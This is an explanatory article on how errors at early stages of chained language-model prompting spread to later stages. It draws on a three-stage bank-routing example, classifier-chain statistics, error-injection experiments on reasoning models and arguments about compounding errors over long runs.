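# Error propagation in chained prompting: how early mistakes spread, and how they are detected and limited

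## What a prompt chain is and how one stage comes to depend on another

Chained prompting uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on a task that is too long or too varied for a single request. A developer splits the task into several calls to the model and includes the output of one call in the prompt for a later one. Error propagation happens when an early call gets something wrong and later calls build on it. The mistake can reach the final answer, but sometimes it makes no difference or a later call corrects it.

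A prompt is the text given to a model, and a prompt template is a prompt with blanks to fill in. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines a prompt chain as two or more templates used in succession, where the output from each one fills in the next. In a slightly wider sense that better suits the research on errors, a prompt chain is any sequence of language-model calls in which the output of one call goes into the prompt of a later one. Each call is a stage, with its own prompt and task. An intermediate output is anything a stage produces for a later stage to use, such as a label, a fact extracted from a document, or a summary.

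Chain-of-thought prompting is different from prompt chaining. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025), a paper on labeling security rules with language models, defines both. Chaining passes output from step to step, while chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning on the way to an answer, which can all happen inside one call. In a prompt chain, ordinary software runs between the calls. It copies the label from one answer into the next template, and the next stage receives only what the software puts there. The software could also log, check or change the label.

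Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which model calls follow code paths laid down in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A prompt chain is a workflow. Its errors are easier to study than an agent's because the stages are the same on every run, and a researcher can change one intermediate output and observe the effect on later stages.

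### A bank's message in three stages

Suppose a customer writes to a bank, "I was charged twice after my card was replaced." The bank runs each message through three stages. The words in braces are blanks that the software fills in.

Stage 1 picks a department:

> A customer of our bank wrote: {message}
> Which department should handle this? Answer with one of: Cards, Payments, Accounts.

Stage 2 picks an issue type from that department's own list:

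> A customer wrote to our {department} department: {message}
> Which of these issue types fits best? {list of issue types for that department}
> Answer with the issue type only.

Stage 3 chooses what to do:

> The {department} department has a case of this type: {issue type}
> Choose one action: refund a charge, send a new card, block the card, correct the account details.

The list for Payments contains "duplicate charge", "unknown payment" and "transfer not received". The list for Cards contains "lost or stolen card", "replacement card not working" and "forgotten PIN". The correct department is Payments, but the message mentions a card and a replacement, so stage 1 could easily answer Cards.

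| Stage | Correct run | Run with a wrong department |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Department | Payments | Cards |
| 2. Issue type | Duplicate charge | Replacement card not working |
| 3. Action | Refund a charge | Send a new card |

Only stage 1 made a mistake of its own. Stage 2 had the whole message in its prompt, including the double charge, but the Cards list has no label for a double charge, so it chose the closest one. Stage 3 could have chosen a refund, but its prompt did not include the message, and a new card is a sensible remedy for a replacement card that does not work. The customer gets a third card but no refund. The wrong department contributed to this result in two ways, by limiting the labels available at stage 2 and by leaving stage 3 without information about the double charge.

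Some banks already run systems like this. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank whose customers can make payments by chat. Each request passes through safety checks, intent, action and confirmation, in that fixed order. The intent stage labels a message such as "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as PAYMENT, and the label determines which specialized stage handles the message next. Before any money moves, the customer must approve, decline or edit the transaction, which gives them a chance to catch a mistaken transfer. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-based system built at the British bank NatWest that questions the customer and then classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. According to the paper, poor routing causes frustration, delay and repeat contacts for customers,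 and manual hand-offs and misdirected work for staff.

It is also not unusual for a message to fit two categories. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced a dataset of 13,083 customer-service queries to banks, sorted into 77 intents, some of which partly overlap.

Intermediate outputs other than labels can also mislead. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives an example from financial analysis. Stage 1 reports a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion, and stage 2 uses this figure to compute an 8.3% rise on the year. In the pipelines the paper describes, each stage receives only the text of the previous stage, without the source documents or any indication of how certain a figure is. The error is harder to catch in the percentage than in the original figure, because a reader would have to know which number the percentage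 came from. An intermediate output may be wrong by accident, or because someone who controls part of the input, such as the customer who writes the message, planted the error.

### Why people build chains

Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) introduced the idea in *AI Chains* under the name Chaining. They argued that smaller, more closely defined tasks would ease three problems with language models of the time: poor multi-step reasoning, repetition in long outputs and strong sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. In one of their examples, the task was to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each problem. A single call produced an impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for some of the problems. A chain did better, with one stage to split the feedback into separate problems, another to make suggestions for each and a last one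 to merge everything. The researchers also recommended opening with a classification stage, like the bank's stage 1, for instance in a chatbot that must identify the type of question before answering it.

They tested the idea on 20 people at a large software company, none of them machine-learning specialists. Each participant did one of two tasks, either the feedback paragraph or a set of English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris, once with a chain and once with a plain text box. Both interfaces used Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model. Two raters, who did not know which interface had produced each result, preferred the chain's result in 85% and 80% of the pairs. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the chain 6.2 for control and 5.4 for transparency, compared with 4.5 and 3.8 for the text box. They took a little longer with the chain (14.6 minutes against 12.4), but the difference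 was not statistically significant.

These results favor chaining, but participants could read and edit each intermediate output, and they often did. With the chain, 77% of their interventions refined the model's text, against 41% with the text box. People making flashcards often deleted topics unrelated to travel so that the next stage would not work on them. Nobody does this checking in the bank's chain. A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to the bank's situation. Wu and colleagues ran a chain on five faulty chart specifications. It identified the broken design rule in all five and offered a useful fix in two, while single calls reasoned correctly about one at most. The test covered only five cases, and one of the researchers judged the results.

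The original motive has weakened since then. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's current models, states that Claude now handles most multistep reasoning internally. The guide still recommends explicit chains to developers who need to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce a particular sequence of steps. A bank plausibly needs both, since it has to account for its decisions and its work is divided among departments whether or not that division helps the model.

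### Cascading errors and unstable formats

Several of the same researchers soon studied what happens when people write their own chains. For *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) worked with two software engineers and three designers for three months. They warned that, because nobody can see inside the model, a poor or unsafe output at one step may cause errors that cascade through all the later steps.

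They also found that chains break when a stage returns output in an unexpected format. Code that calls a function in an ordinary program can rely on getting the same type of value every time, but a call to a language model gives no such guarantee. If a user edits one prompt, that stage may start returning a numbered list instead of short phrases, and the next stage, written for short phrases, fails. In the bank example, stage 1 might answer "This looks like a matter for Payments" when the software expects only "Payments". The software then looks up a list of issue types under that whole sentence and finds nothing.

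An output can be fine on its own and still be wrong for the next stage. One participant in the *PromptChainer* study built a chain that first outlined a story and then expanded each point into a paragraph. He wanted the story to close with "The End", so he had the outline stage add those words as its last point. The next stage would have expanded them into a paragraph that repeated "The End" over and over.

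Format errors are easy to fix today. For classification, Anthropic's guide advises developers to give the model a field that accepts only values from a fixed list, or to use structured outputs, a feature that holds the response to a set format. Neither method would block a wrong answer of "Cards", because "Cards" is on the bank's list of departments. That answer would pass to the next stage, whereas a malformed one tends to stop the chain and get noticed.

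### Classifier chains, the statistical counterpart

*PromptChainer* bases its warning on observations of a handful of people at work and gives no error rates for it. Statisticians had already measured something very similar in multi-label classification, where a program may give one item several labels, such as tagging a news article with both "economy" and "elections". The simplest method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. A classifier chain runs these classifiers in order and gives each one the earlier classifiers' answers as extra input, because, for example, an article about elections is more likely to be about politics too.

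*Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019), a review by the researchers who developed the method, describes the standard procedure as following a path down a tree of probabilities. At each label, the chain takes the more likely branch and never goes back. In the review's example with three labels, this path ends at a combination with probability 0.268, although another combination has 0.288. So a chain can settle on a less likely answer even when every probability along the way is correct. Stage 1 of the bank's chain commits early in the same way when it passes only the most likely department to the next stage.

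The deeper problem is a mismatch between training and use. Call the item x and its true labels y₁, y₂ and so on. The classifier for the third label is trained on x, y₁ and y₂. When the chain runs on a new item, the true labels are unknown, so the classifier gets the predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ instead. It learned to rely on earlier labels that were always correct, but some of these predictions are wrong.

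Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, asked when this matters. They trained chains on 500 random orderings of the labels in each of three standard data sets, and compared the error at each position with that of separate classifiers. On two data sets the chain did worse from the start, and its disadvantage grew with position. On the third it did better at the first positions and worse later. So the length of the chain matters. Accuracy also matters, because near-perfect classifiers pass on few errors, and so does order, because it is safer to put easy labels first.

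The remaining factor is dependence between the labels. The stronger it is, the more a classifier relies on the earlier answers, and the more those answers can help or harm it. In an experiment on artificial data with strongly dependent labels, the chain beat separate classifiers when there were few labels, but could not extend that gain beyond 15 labels. With weak dependence, its performance was already declining at five labels.

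Their remedy, nested stacking, trains each classifier on the labels predicted by earlier classifiers, so that its training data contain the kind of mistakes it will encounter in use. Nested stacking made significantly fewer errors per label than the original chain on eight of 11 data sets. It tended to help where there were many labels or where accuracy was low. But when an item counted as correct only if all its labels were right, the original chain was significantly better on six data sets and nested stacking on one. On a data set about yeast genes, nested stacking cut the share of wrong labels from 22.4% to 20.7% but raised the share of items with at least one wrong label from 81.0% to 84.7%. This may be partly because, as Senge and colleagues note, noisy labels are more realistic to train on but make the relation between one label and the next harder to learn.

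A similar mismatch arises when testing prompt chains, although nobody trains the bank's stage 2 on departments. A developer who tries out stage 2 will naturally fill in the correct department. *PromptChainer* offered a testing block for this purpose, which let users run one stage on their own examples, apart from the rest of the chain. The accuracy measured this way holds for messages that stage 1 has sorted correctly, but the developer learns almost nothing about how stage 2 handles the others.

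In the bank's prompt chain, an early mistake can rule out the right answer at a later stage, which cannot happen in a classifier chain. Once stage 1 outputs Cards, stage 2 cannot answer "duplicate charge". Every classifier in a classifier chain still receives the original item x and can answer yes or no regardless of the earlier answers.

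## What becomes of a wrong intermediate output

A wrong department does not always make the bank's answer wrong. Suppose the developer had listed "duplicate charge" under both Cards and Payments, and stage 1 again answers Cards for the customer with the double charge. Stage 2 may pass the error on by still choosing "replacement card not working". It may silently ignore the error by choosing "duplicate charge" because the message mentions one, without commenting on the department. Or it may openly correct the error by writing that the case belongs to Payments before it chooses "duplicate charge".

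Ignoring the error and correcting it both count as a rescue, meaning a correct final answer despite a wrong intermediate output, but they leave different records. If stage 2 openly corrects the error, the software could move the case to Payments. If stage 2 ignores it, the case stays on file under Cards, which may cause errors in any other program that reads the file. The bank's actual stage 2 cannot openly correct the error, because its prompt asks only for the issue type. Someone reading its logs might find the right issue type next to the wrong department and be unable to tell whether the model had detected the conflict.

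Wrong final answers also have different sources. An inherited error is a wrong output that would have been right if the stage had received a correct intermediate output. A fresh error is one that a stage makes on correct input. A wrong answer that follows a wrong department is not always inherited, because stage 2 might have confused "duplicate charge" with "unknown payment" even when choosing from the correct Payments list. The propagation rate is the share of cases with a wrong intermediate output that end in a wrong final answer. It includes failures that would have happened anyway, so it can overstate the harm caused by stage 1's errors.

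### What a wrong first stage costs

In a chain of two stages, let *a* be the accuracy of stage 1. Let *c* be the share of correct final answers among the inputs that stage 1 got right, and *r* the share among the inputs that it got wrong, which is the rescue rate. Every input belongs to one of these two groups, so the overall accuracy is the average of *c* and *r*, weighted by the size of each group:

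> final accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·r

The propagation rate is 1 − *r*. If stage 1 were perfect and *c* stayed the same, final accuracy would simply be *c*. Subtracting the formula from *c* gives the accuracy lost to stage 1's mistakes:

> loss = (1 − a)·(c − r)

Suppose *c* is 90% and *r* is 10%, so that 90% of stage 1's errors end in a wrong answer. If stage 1 is right 80% of the time, its mistakes lower the chain's accuracy by 16 percentage points. If it is right 98% of the time, they lower it by 1.6 points, although the propagation rate is still 90%.

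*Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives real counts of the same thing in a two-stage image-search system for business dashboards, which are screens full of charts. For a request such as "Find the highest bar in the top-right bar chart", stage 1 picks out the chart and crops the picture to it, and stage 2 draws a box around the bar. Stage 1 combines an object detector with a check by a language model that can read images, and stage 2 is an image model trained for the task, so these are not two ordinary prompts. But stage 2 depends on stage 1 as it would in a prompt chain, because it receives only the crop.

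The researchers also ran stage 2 separately on the true chart for every case, which gives the last column below.

| Stage 1 | Cases | Chain failed | Chain succeeded | Stage 2 succeeded on the true chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong chart | 38 | 24 | 14 | 27 |
| Right chart | 376 | 150 | 226 | 225 |
| All | 414 | 174 | 240 | 252 |

Here *a* is 90.8%, *c* is 60.1% and *r* is 36.8%, and the formula reproduces the observed accuracy of 58.0%. The propagation rate is 24 out of 38, or 63.2%. But even when stage 1 found the right chart, 39.9% of cases failed, so a perfect stage 1 would raise the accuracy of the whole system only from 58.0% to 60.1%, if *c* stayed the same. The formula also suggests that improving *c* would help more than improving stage 1, since each extra point of *c* adds about 0.91 points to the final accuracy, while each extra point of stage 1 accuracy adds about 0.23 (the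 gap between *c* and *r*).

The 63.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on 38 cases. Wrong charts led to failure in 8 of 17 cases on the test set and 16 of 21 on the validation set.

What becomes of a wrong output also depends on what counts as wrong. The researchers counted stage 1 as right if the overlap between its box and the true chart covered more than half of the two boxes' combined area. A box can fall short of that and still contain the bar the user asked for, leaving stage 2 little to repair. This is how the researchers explain 12 of the 14 rescues. Another 15 cases failed after stage 1 was counted as right, even though stage 2 succeeded when given the true chart. The researchers blame crops that cut off part of what stage 2 needed. A department label is either right or wrong, so the bank would not have this difficulty at stage 1. It would if stage 1 wrote a summary, because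 a summary with a mistake may still contain the one fact the next stage uses.

### Why errors that occur together prove little

The dashboard system failed in 63.2% of cases after a wrong chart and in 39.9% after a correct one. Propagation could explain the difference, but the same pattern can arise without it.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 messages, half of them clear and half vague. Stage 1 gets 20 of the clear messages and 180 of the vague ones wrong. Stage 2 does not use stage 1's answer, and gets 5% of clear messages and 45% of vague ones wrong. The final answer is wrong in 82 of the 200 cases where stage 1 was wrong (41%), and in 168 of the 800 where it was right (21%). Stage 1 caused none of these failures, and the rates differ only because vague messages are hard for both stages.

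To test whether a failure was inherited from a wrong intermediate output, one can replace that output with the correct one and rerun the rest of the chain. The last column of the dashboard table gives the results of this test. Of the 24 cases that failed after a wrong chart, 15 succeeded with the true chart, so those errors were inherited. The other nine failed even with the true chart. The 38 cases with wrong charts were not especially hard for stage 2, which succeeded on 71% of them when given the true chart, compared with 60% of the rest. With so few cases, that gap may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that hard inputs explain the failures.

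With the true chart in every case, accuracy was 60.9%, slightly above the 60.1% that the formula predicted by assuming that the 38 cases would do only as well as the others. The replacement turned 30 failures into successes but also 18 successes into failures, which suggests that small changes in a crop can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

Language models add another source of variation because they usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) therefore defines a stage's sensitivity as the unmodified chain's average error rate minus its average error rate after someone replaces or alters that stage's content. When the model's output is random, both averages need repeated runs. A positive difference shows that the change reduces error, but not that the stage is the only cause. In the bank's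 original chain, replacing Cards with Payments would fix the double-charge case, but adding "duplicate charge" to the Cards list might fix it too.

A better prompt for a stage may not help, even when replacing that stage's output with the correct one does. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) describes a chain in which one stage picks a software tool and fills in its inputs, such as an order number. Supplying that stage's correct output by hand improved results more than any other change in the study, but adding examples of corrected outputs to its prompt made the chain's results worse. According to the paper, the next stage had adapted to the old, faulty format and could not handle the new one.

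### Planting an error and running the rest again

Researchers can also take a successful run, insert a mistake and rerun everything that follows. The original success shows that the model can solve the problem, so a failure in the rerun is less likely to be due to a hard input. Researchers have mostly done this with chain-of-thought reasoning inside a single call, altering one written step instead of the output of a separate stage.

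Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on three standard question sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles involving logic, language or arithmetic). They kept 7,691 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. In each answer, they altered one step, removed the steps after it, and had the model continue. In the arithmetic problems they changed a number or an operator. In the others they inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was the answer.

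This produced 21,238 classifiable continuations, which were sorted with the help of another language model. Overall, the model silently ignored 45.3% of the planted errors, openly corrected 26.9% and passed on 27.8%. These shares varied widely across the three collections.

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Ignored | Corrected | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
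| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model passed on more errors when the questions were harder for it. The table alone does not establish this, because only the GSM8K problems had altered numbers and operators. Jia and Mu therefore also planted false claims in GSM8K solutions, and the model passed on 6.5% of them. When they altered numbers in the hardest arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, the rate was 64.5%. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a category called global facts. The size of the numerical change hardly mattered, since adding one to a number did about as much damage as doubling it.

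A plausible explanation is that the model can solve an easy problem without the altered step but has little else to rely on when the problem is hard. If so, first-stage errors are most harmful on hard problems, where they are also most common.

The figures for errors passed on are more reliable than the split between ignored and corrected errors. Jia and Mu had the judge reclassify the rescued continuations under four versions of its instructions, and the share counted as silently ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Much of the disagreement concerned cases where the model calculated with the right number without mentioning the wrong one. Two people then labeled 500 continuations independently. They moved 86 of 119 supposed corrections to the ignored group, so the true share of open corrections is probably well below 26.9%.

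Human labels also lowered the propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard. In a small random sample, the automatic method counted 11 of 25 errors as passed on, while the human labelers counted six. The automatic method had misread some final answers. The order of the three collections stayed the same.

The experiment gave similar results with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was less accurate on the same questions and passed on 57.2% of errors overall. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to write out long reasoning, passed on far fewer errors, with rates of 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

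Other models trained for reasoning recover well too. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine of them, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model could solve. They made one of seven changes, from a harmless paraphrase to an invented mathematical fact, at five points in each chain of thought and let the model continue eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight attempts. Larger models generally did better.

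Recovery often came with expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning to remove such phrases, accuracy fell. Irrelevant or misleading insertions also made some chains of thought more than 200% longer, so a chain with a high rescue rate may still take more time and computation because of its errors.

Both studies kept only problems that the models had initially solved. This makes the effect of a planted error easy to see, but it probably underestimates the propagation rate in real chains, where the first stages tend to fail on harder inputs. The planted errors are also artificial. Jia and Mu concede that no model would spontaneously write some of the claims they inserted, and a model may reject an odd claim more easily than a natural mistake such as "Cards".

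### Whether early or late errors do more harm

In Jia and Mu's experiment, the model passed on 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning, 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of those three-quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues also found that early changes did more damage. This fits the common view that an early mistake contaminates everything after it.

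Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, concluded instead that late errors do more harm than early ones. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and found that, in four-step solutions, slightly altering a number lowered accuracy by 14.64 percentage points at step 2, 29.56 at step 3 and 51.69 at step 4. They argue that an early error often prompts the model to reconsider, whereas near the end the model is already committed to a line of reasoning. They used this experiment as the basis for ASCoT, a method that checks late reasoning steps more strictly than early ones.

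The studies conflict partly because their latest errors come at different points. In the ASCoT experiment, the latest error was in step 4 of 4, so no later step could repair it, and the altered number may have been the answer itself. In the other two studies, the latest errors came three-quarters and nine-tenths of the way through, when the model usually still had some reasoning to do. This difference can explain the largest drop in the ASCoT experiment, but not why an error in step 3 was worse than one in step 2.

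The kind of problem may also matter. The ASCoT problems were all school arithmetic, which made up only about a tenth of the continuations from Jia and Mu. Most of the rest contained a false claim in words. An early false claim can shape the whole argument, whereas a model can recalculate a wrong number as long as it can still see the original problem.

An error's position is also hard to separate from the number of steps that remain. Jia and Mu found that the model passed on 19.7% of errors when one or two steps were left and 41.0% when nine or more were left. When they compared only cases with three or four steps left, the rate no longer declined steadily with position. It was 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. They attribute the high rate for late errors mainly to short but difficult problems from BIG-Bench Hard.

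The ASCoT paper is also inconsistent. Its appendix gives nearly equal drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points for altered numbers at steps 2, 3 and 4, which do not fit the figures in the main text. The case that early errors matter more is therefore somewhat stronger, with two larger studies behind it, but neither side has shown that position matters independently of the problem's difficulty and the amount of work remaining.

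*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) examined chains of separate calls in which one call makes a plan, another carries it out and a third criticizes the result. The great majority of failures that the chain could not recover from began with a flawed plan. With GPT-4o as planner, the plan introduced an error in 40.49% of cases on AgiEval, a collection of exam questions. Planning may account for most of the unrecoverable failures simply because it is the hardest of the three jobs, so the finding does not show that an error in the plan does more harm than an equally serious error later on.

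### Errors stored in a chatbot's memory

Some chatbots keep notes on a user and add them to the prompt in later conversations, so an answer given today can become an intermediate output for an answer next month. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted errors in such a system and tracked them.

Researchers constructed 144 conversations of 15 turns each, about topics such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. At the third turn, they replaced the chatbot's answer with either a correct one or a version of it with one false fact. The false fact could then affect later turns if the chatbot wrote it into its memory or the user asked a follow-up question based on it. To separate these effects, the researchers ran each conversation in four versions, with the error entering through memory, the next question, both or neither. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct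 played the chatbot, and a larger Qwen model played the user.

The error's influence on ordinary answers faded quickly. One turn after the error, the share of answers that repeated or relied on it was higher than in the error-free version by 58.4 percentage points for Qwen and 64.2 points for OLMo. After 12 turns, the differences were 4.0 and 6.7 points.

The error faded partly because later questions often had nothing to do with the false fact. Even after the error had disappeared from ordinary answers, the researchers could bring it back by asking about the fact directly. Such an error has not been corrected, and it would be premature to say that it was ignored.

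How long an error lasts also depends on how the memory works. In the main experiment, the chatbot rewrote its notes after every turn, and the error gradually dropped out of them. In a second version, the system stored each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant ones. The false entry stayed, and the effect on memory remained high to the end.

Errors that entered through memory generally lasted longer than errors that entered through the user's next question. The researchers confirmed this, in Qwen only, by restoring the conversation, the memory, or both just before the third turn after the error. They then measured how much more often direct questions brought out the false fact than in a conversation that never contained it. Restoring only the conversation reduced this remaining effect by 27.5%, restoring only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and restoring both reduced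 it by 98.3%.

These numbers cover only errors that had already reached the memory. The researchers dropped conversations in which the false fact was not stored, and a few in which the correct answer failed to produce clean notes, leaving 125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. The study therefore does not show how often a chatbot's mistakes enter its memory. The researchers used a language model to label whether each answer contained the error. A second model, used as a check, flagged fewer errors, but the pattern over time was the same.

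### From one call to several

Most of the experiments with planted errors took place inside a single call, where the original question stays in view. This is one reason their propagation rates do not transfer directly to a prompt chain. Jia and Mu made the model continue from the middle of its answer because a new turn would have let it solve the problem again from the question. A later stage that receives the original input can do the same, so it might correct more errors than their figures suggest. The bank's stage 3 cannot do this without the customer's message, and *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) traces large losses of accuracy to this kind of missing information.

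Whether a model corrects a mistake may also depend on who made it. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they do correct in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the rate by 89.3%, so the models evidently could correct themselves but did not.

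In a prompt chain, stage 2 receives stage 1's output as outside text in its prompt, even if the same model wrote it. That should make correction more likely than within one call. But the bank's prompt presents the department as a settled fact ("A customer wrote to our Cards department"), which gives the model little reason to question it. None of these studies tested such wording. A model that must answer with a bare label also can't write "wait" and reconsider, unless it reasons before it answers.

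Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this more directly in systems where separate model calls, or agents, exchange messages. They ran three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a simple sequence, a debate and a vote. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error added either to one agent's input or to the input all agents shared. Another model measured how much the content of each agent's input and output differed between the two runs.

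From these measurements they estimated how strongly each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined the estimates along the route that messages take. The combined estimates predicted quite well which conditions would let the most error through to the end, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ordering). A simpler statistical model that ignored the individual agents reached 0.47. So it seems possible to learn a good deal about a whole chain by testing its stages one at a time, provided that the tests include faulty input.

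However, Yu and colleagues' scores measure changes in content, and a message can change a great deal without making the final answer wrong. To measure the actual propagation rate, the bank would have to collect messages that stage 1 had sorted wrongly and count how many ended in the wrong action. Rerunning those messages with the correct department would show how many of the failures stage 1 had caused.

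## How errors add up over many steps

The bank's chain has three stages, but other chains have thirty, and an agent may take hundreds of steps on one job. Even a very reliable step then gets many chances to fail. Compounding is the fall in the chance of a fully correct run as the number of steps grows. The standard argument for it has four premises:

- Every step must be right for the run to succeed.
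- Every step succeeds with the same probability, *p*.
- Steps fail independently, so a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely.
- Nothing later in the run corrects an error.

Under these assumptions, two steps both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. A run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time if *p* is 0.99, and 90% of the time if *p* is 0.999.

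The formula also works in reverse. Let *H*, the horizon, be the length at which the chance of success falls to some level *s*. Then *p* to the power *H* equals *s*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* · ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), or

> H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
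| 0.999 | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

If the chance *p* of getting each step right stays fixed below 1, the chance of completing a run successfully falls toward zero as the run gets longer. But small improvements in *p* can make much longer runs possible. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to a single-step test score, yet it lets the model do runs ten times as long with the same chance of success. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the horizon formula and take this more optimistic view. When *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so the length of task a model can finish may keep doubling while its scores on short tasks barely change.

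### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, popularized a pessimistic view of how errors add up in autoregressive models. These models, which include ChatGPT and Claude, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. LeCun called them "doomed" because, if each token has a fixed chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole text is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 500-token answer, roughly a page, would be correct less than 1% of the time.

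Models plainly do better than that. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, blame the premise that every token is equally risky. They distinguish a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from all the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. A slip in an ordinary token, such as a clumsy synonym, usually has no effect on what follows. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, then

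> chance of a correct text ≈ (1 − error rate of key tokens)ᵏ · (1 − error rate of other tokens)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the error rate of the other tokens to approach zero as context accumulates, so the overall error would depend mainly on *k*. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

How much this helps with long texts depends on how quickly *k* grows. The table below assumes nine key tokens in the first 100, a 1% error rate for each, and no errors elsewhere.

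| Growth in the number of key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 91% | 75% | 40% |
| With the logarithm of length | 91% | 87% | 83% |
| None after the first nine | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Arbuzov and colleagues favor the last three rows, but this is a hypothesis. If key tokens stay at 9% of all tokens, the first row applies, and the decay is still exponential, only about 11 times slower. At one point they describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable", which is hard to reconcile with the other rows. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on a single benchmark. They give good reasons to reject a uniform error rate, but much weaker reasons to think that long texts avoid exponential decay.

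The rebuttal applies less to prompt chains, because developers design stages to make the decisions that later stages need. A stage that outputs "Cards" instead of "Payments" has got a key token wrong, almost by definition. Some errors are still harmless. If the bank refunds both duplicate charges and unknown payments, stage 2 can confuse the two without changing the action.

### When failures are not independent

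If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, but we don't know how their failures are related, we can only put bounds on the chance that all of them succeed. It is highest, at *p*, when every step fails on the same inputs. It is lowest when each step fails on different inputs, at 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative. For ten steps at 99%, the range is 90% to 99%, and independent failures would give *p*ⁿ, or 90.4%. Dependence between failures can therefore lower the success rate of a short, reliable chain only slightly, but it can raise it much more. For 100 steps at 99%, the range is zero to 99%, so knowing the average accuracy of the steps barely narrows down the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

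In practice, failures tend to fall on the same inputs, such as the bank's vague messages. Suppose every step handles the clear half of the messages perfectly and gets the vague half right 98% of the time, for an average of 99%. Over 100 steps, all the clear messages and 13% of the vague ones come through, which makes 57% overall instead of the 37% calculated from the average. When inputs differ in difficulty, the result is always higher than the *p*ⁿ calculated from the average, although in this example the gain is all in the clear messages.

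*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports repeated tests of GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The chance of a flawless run can also be lower than *p*ⁿ if *p* was measured on short runs and the steps get harder as the run gets longer. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 steps. A constant *p* would have to be about 95.5% to give that result, which is lower than the model's accuracy on the first step, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way.

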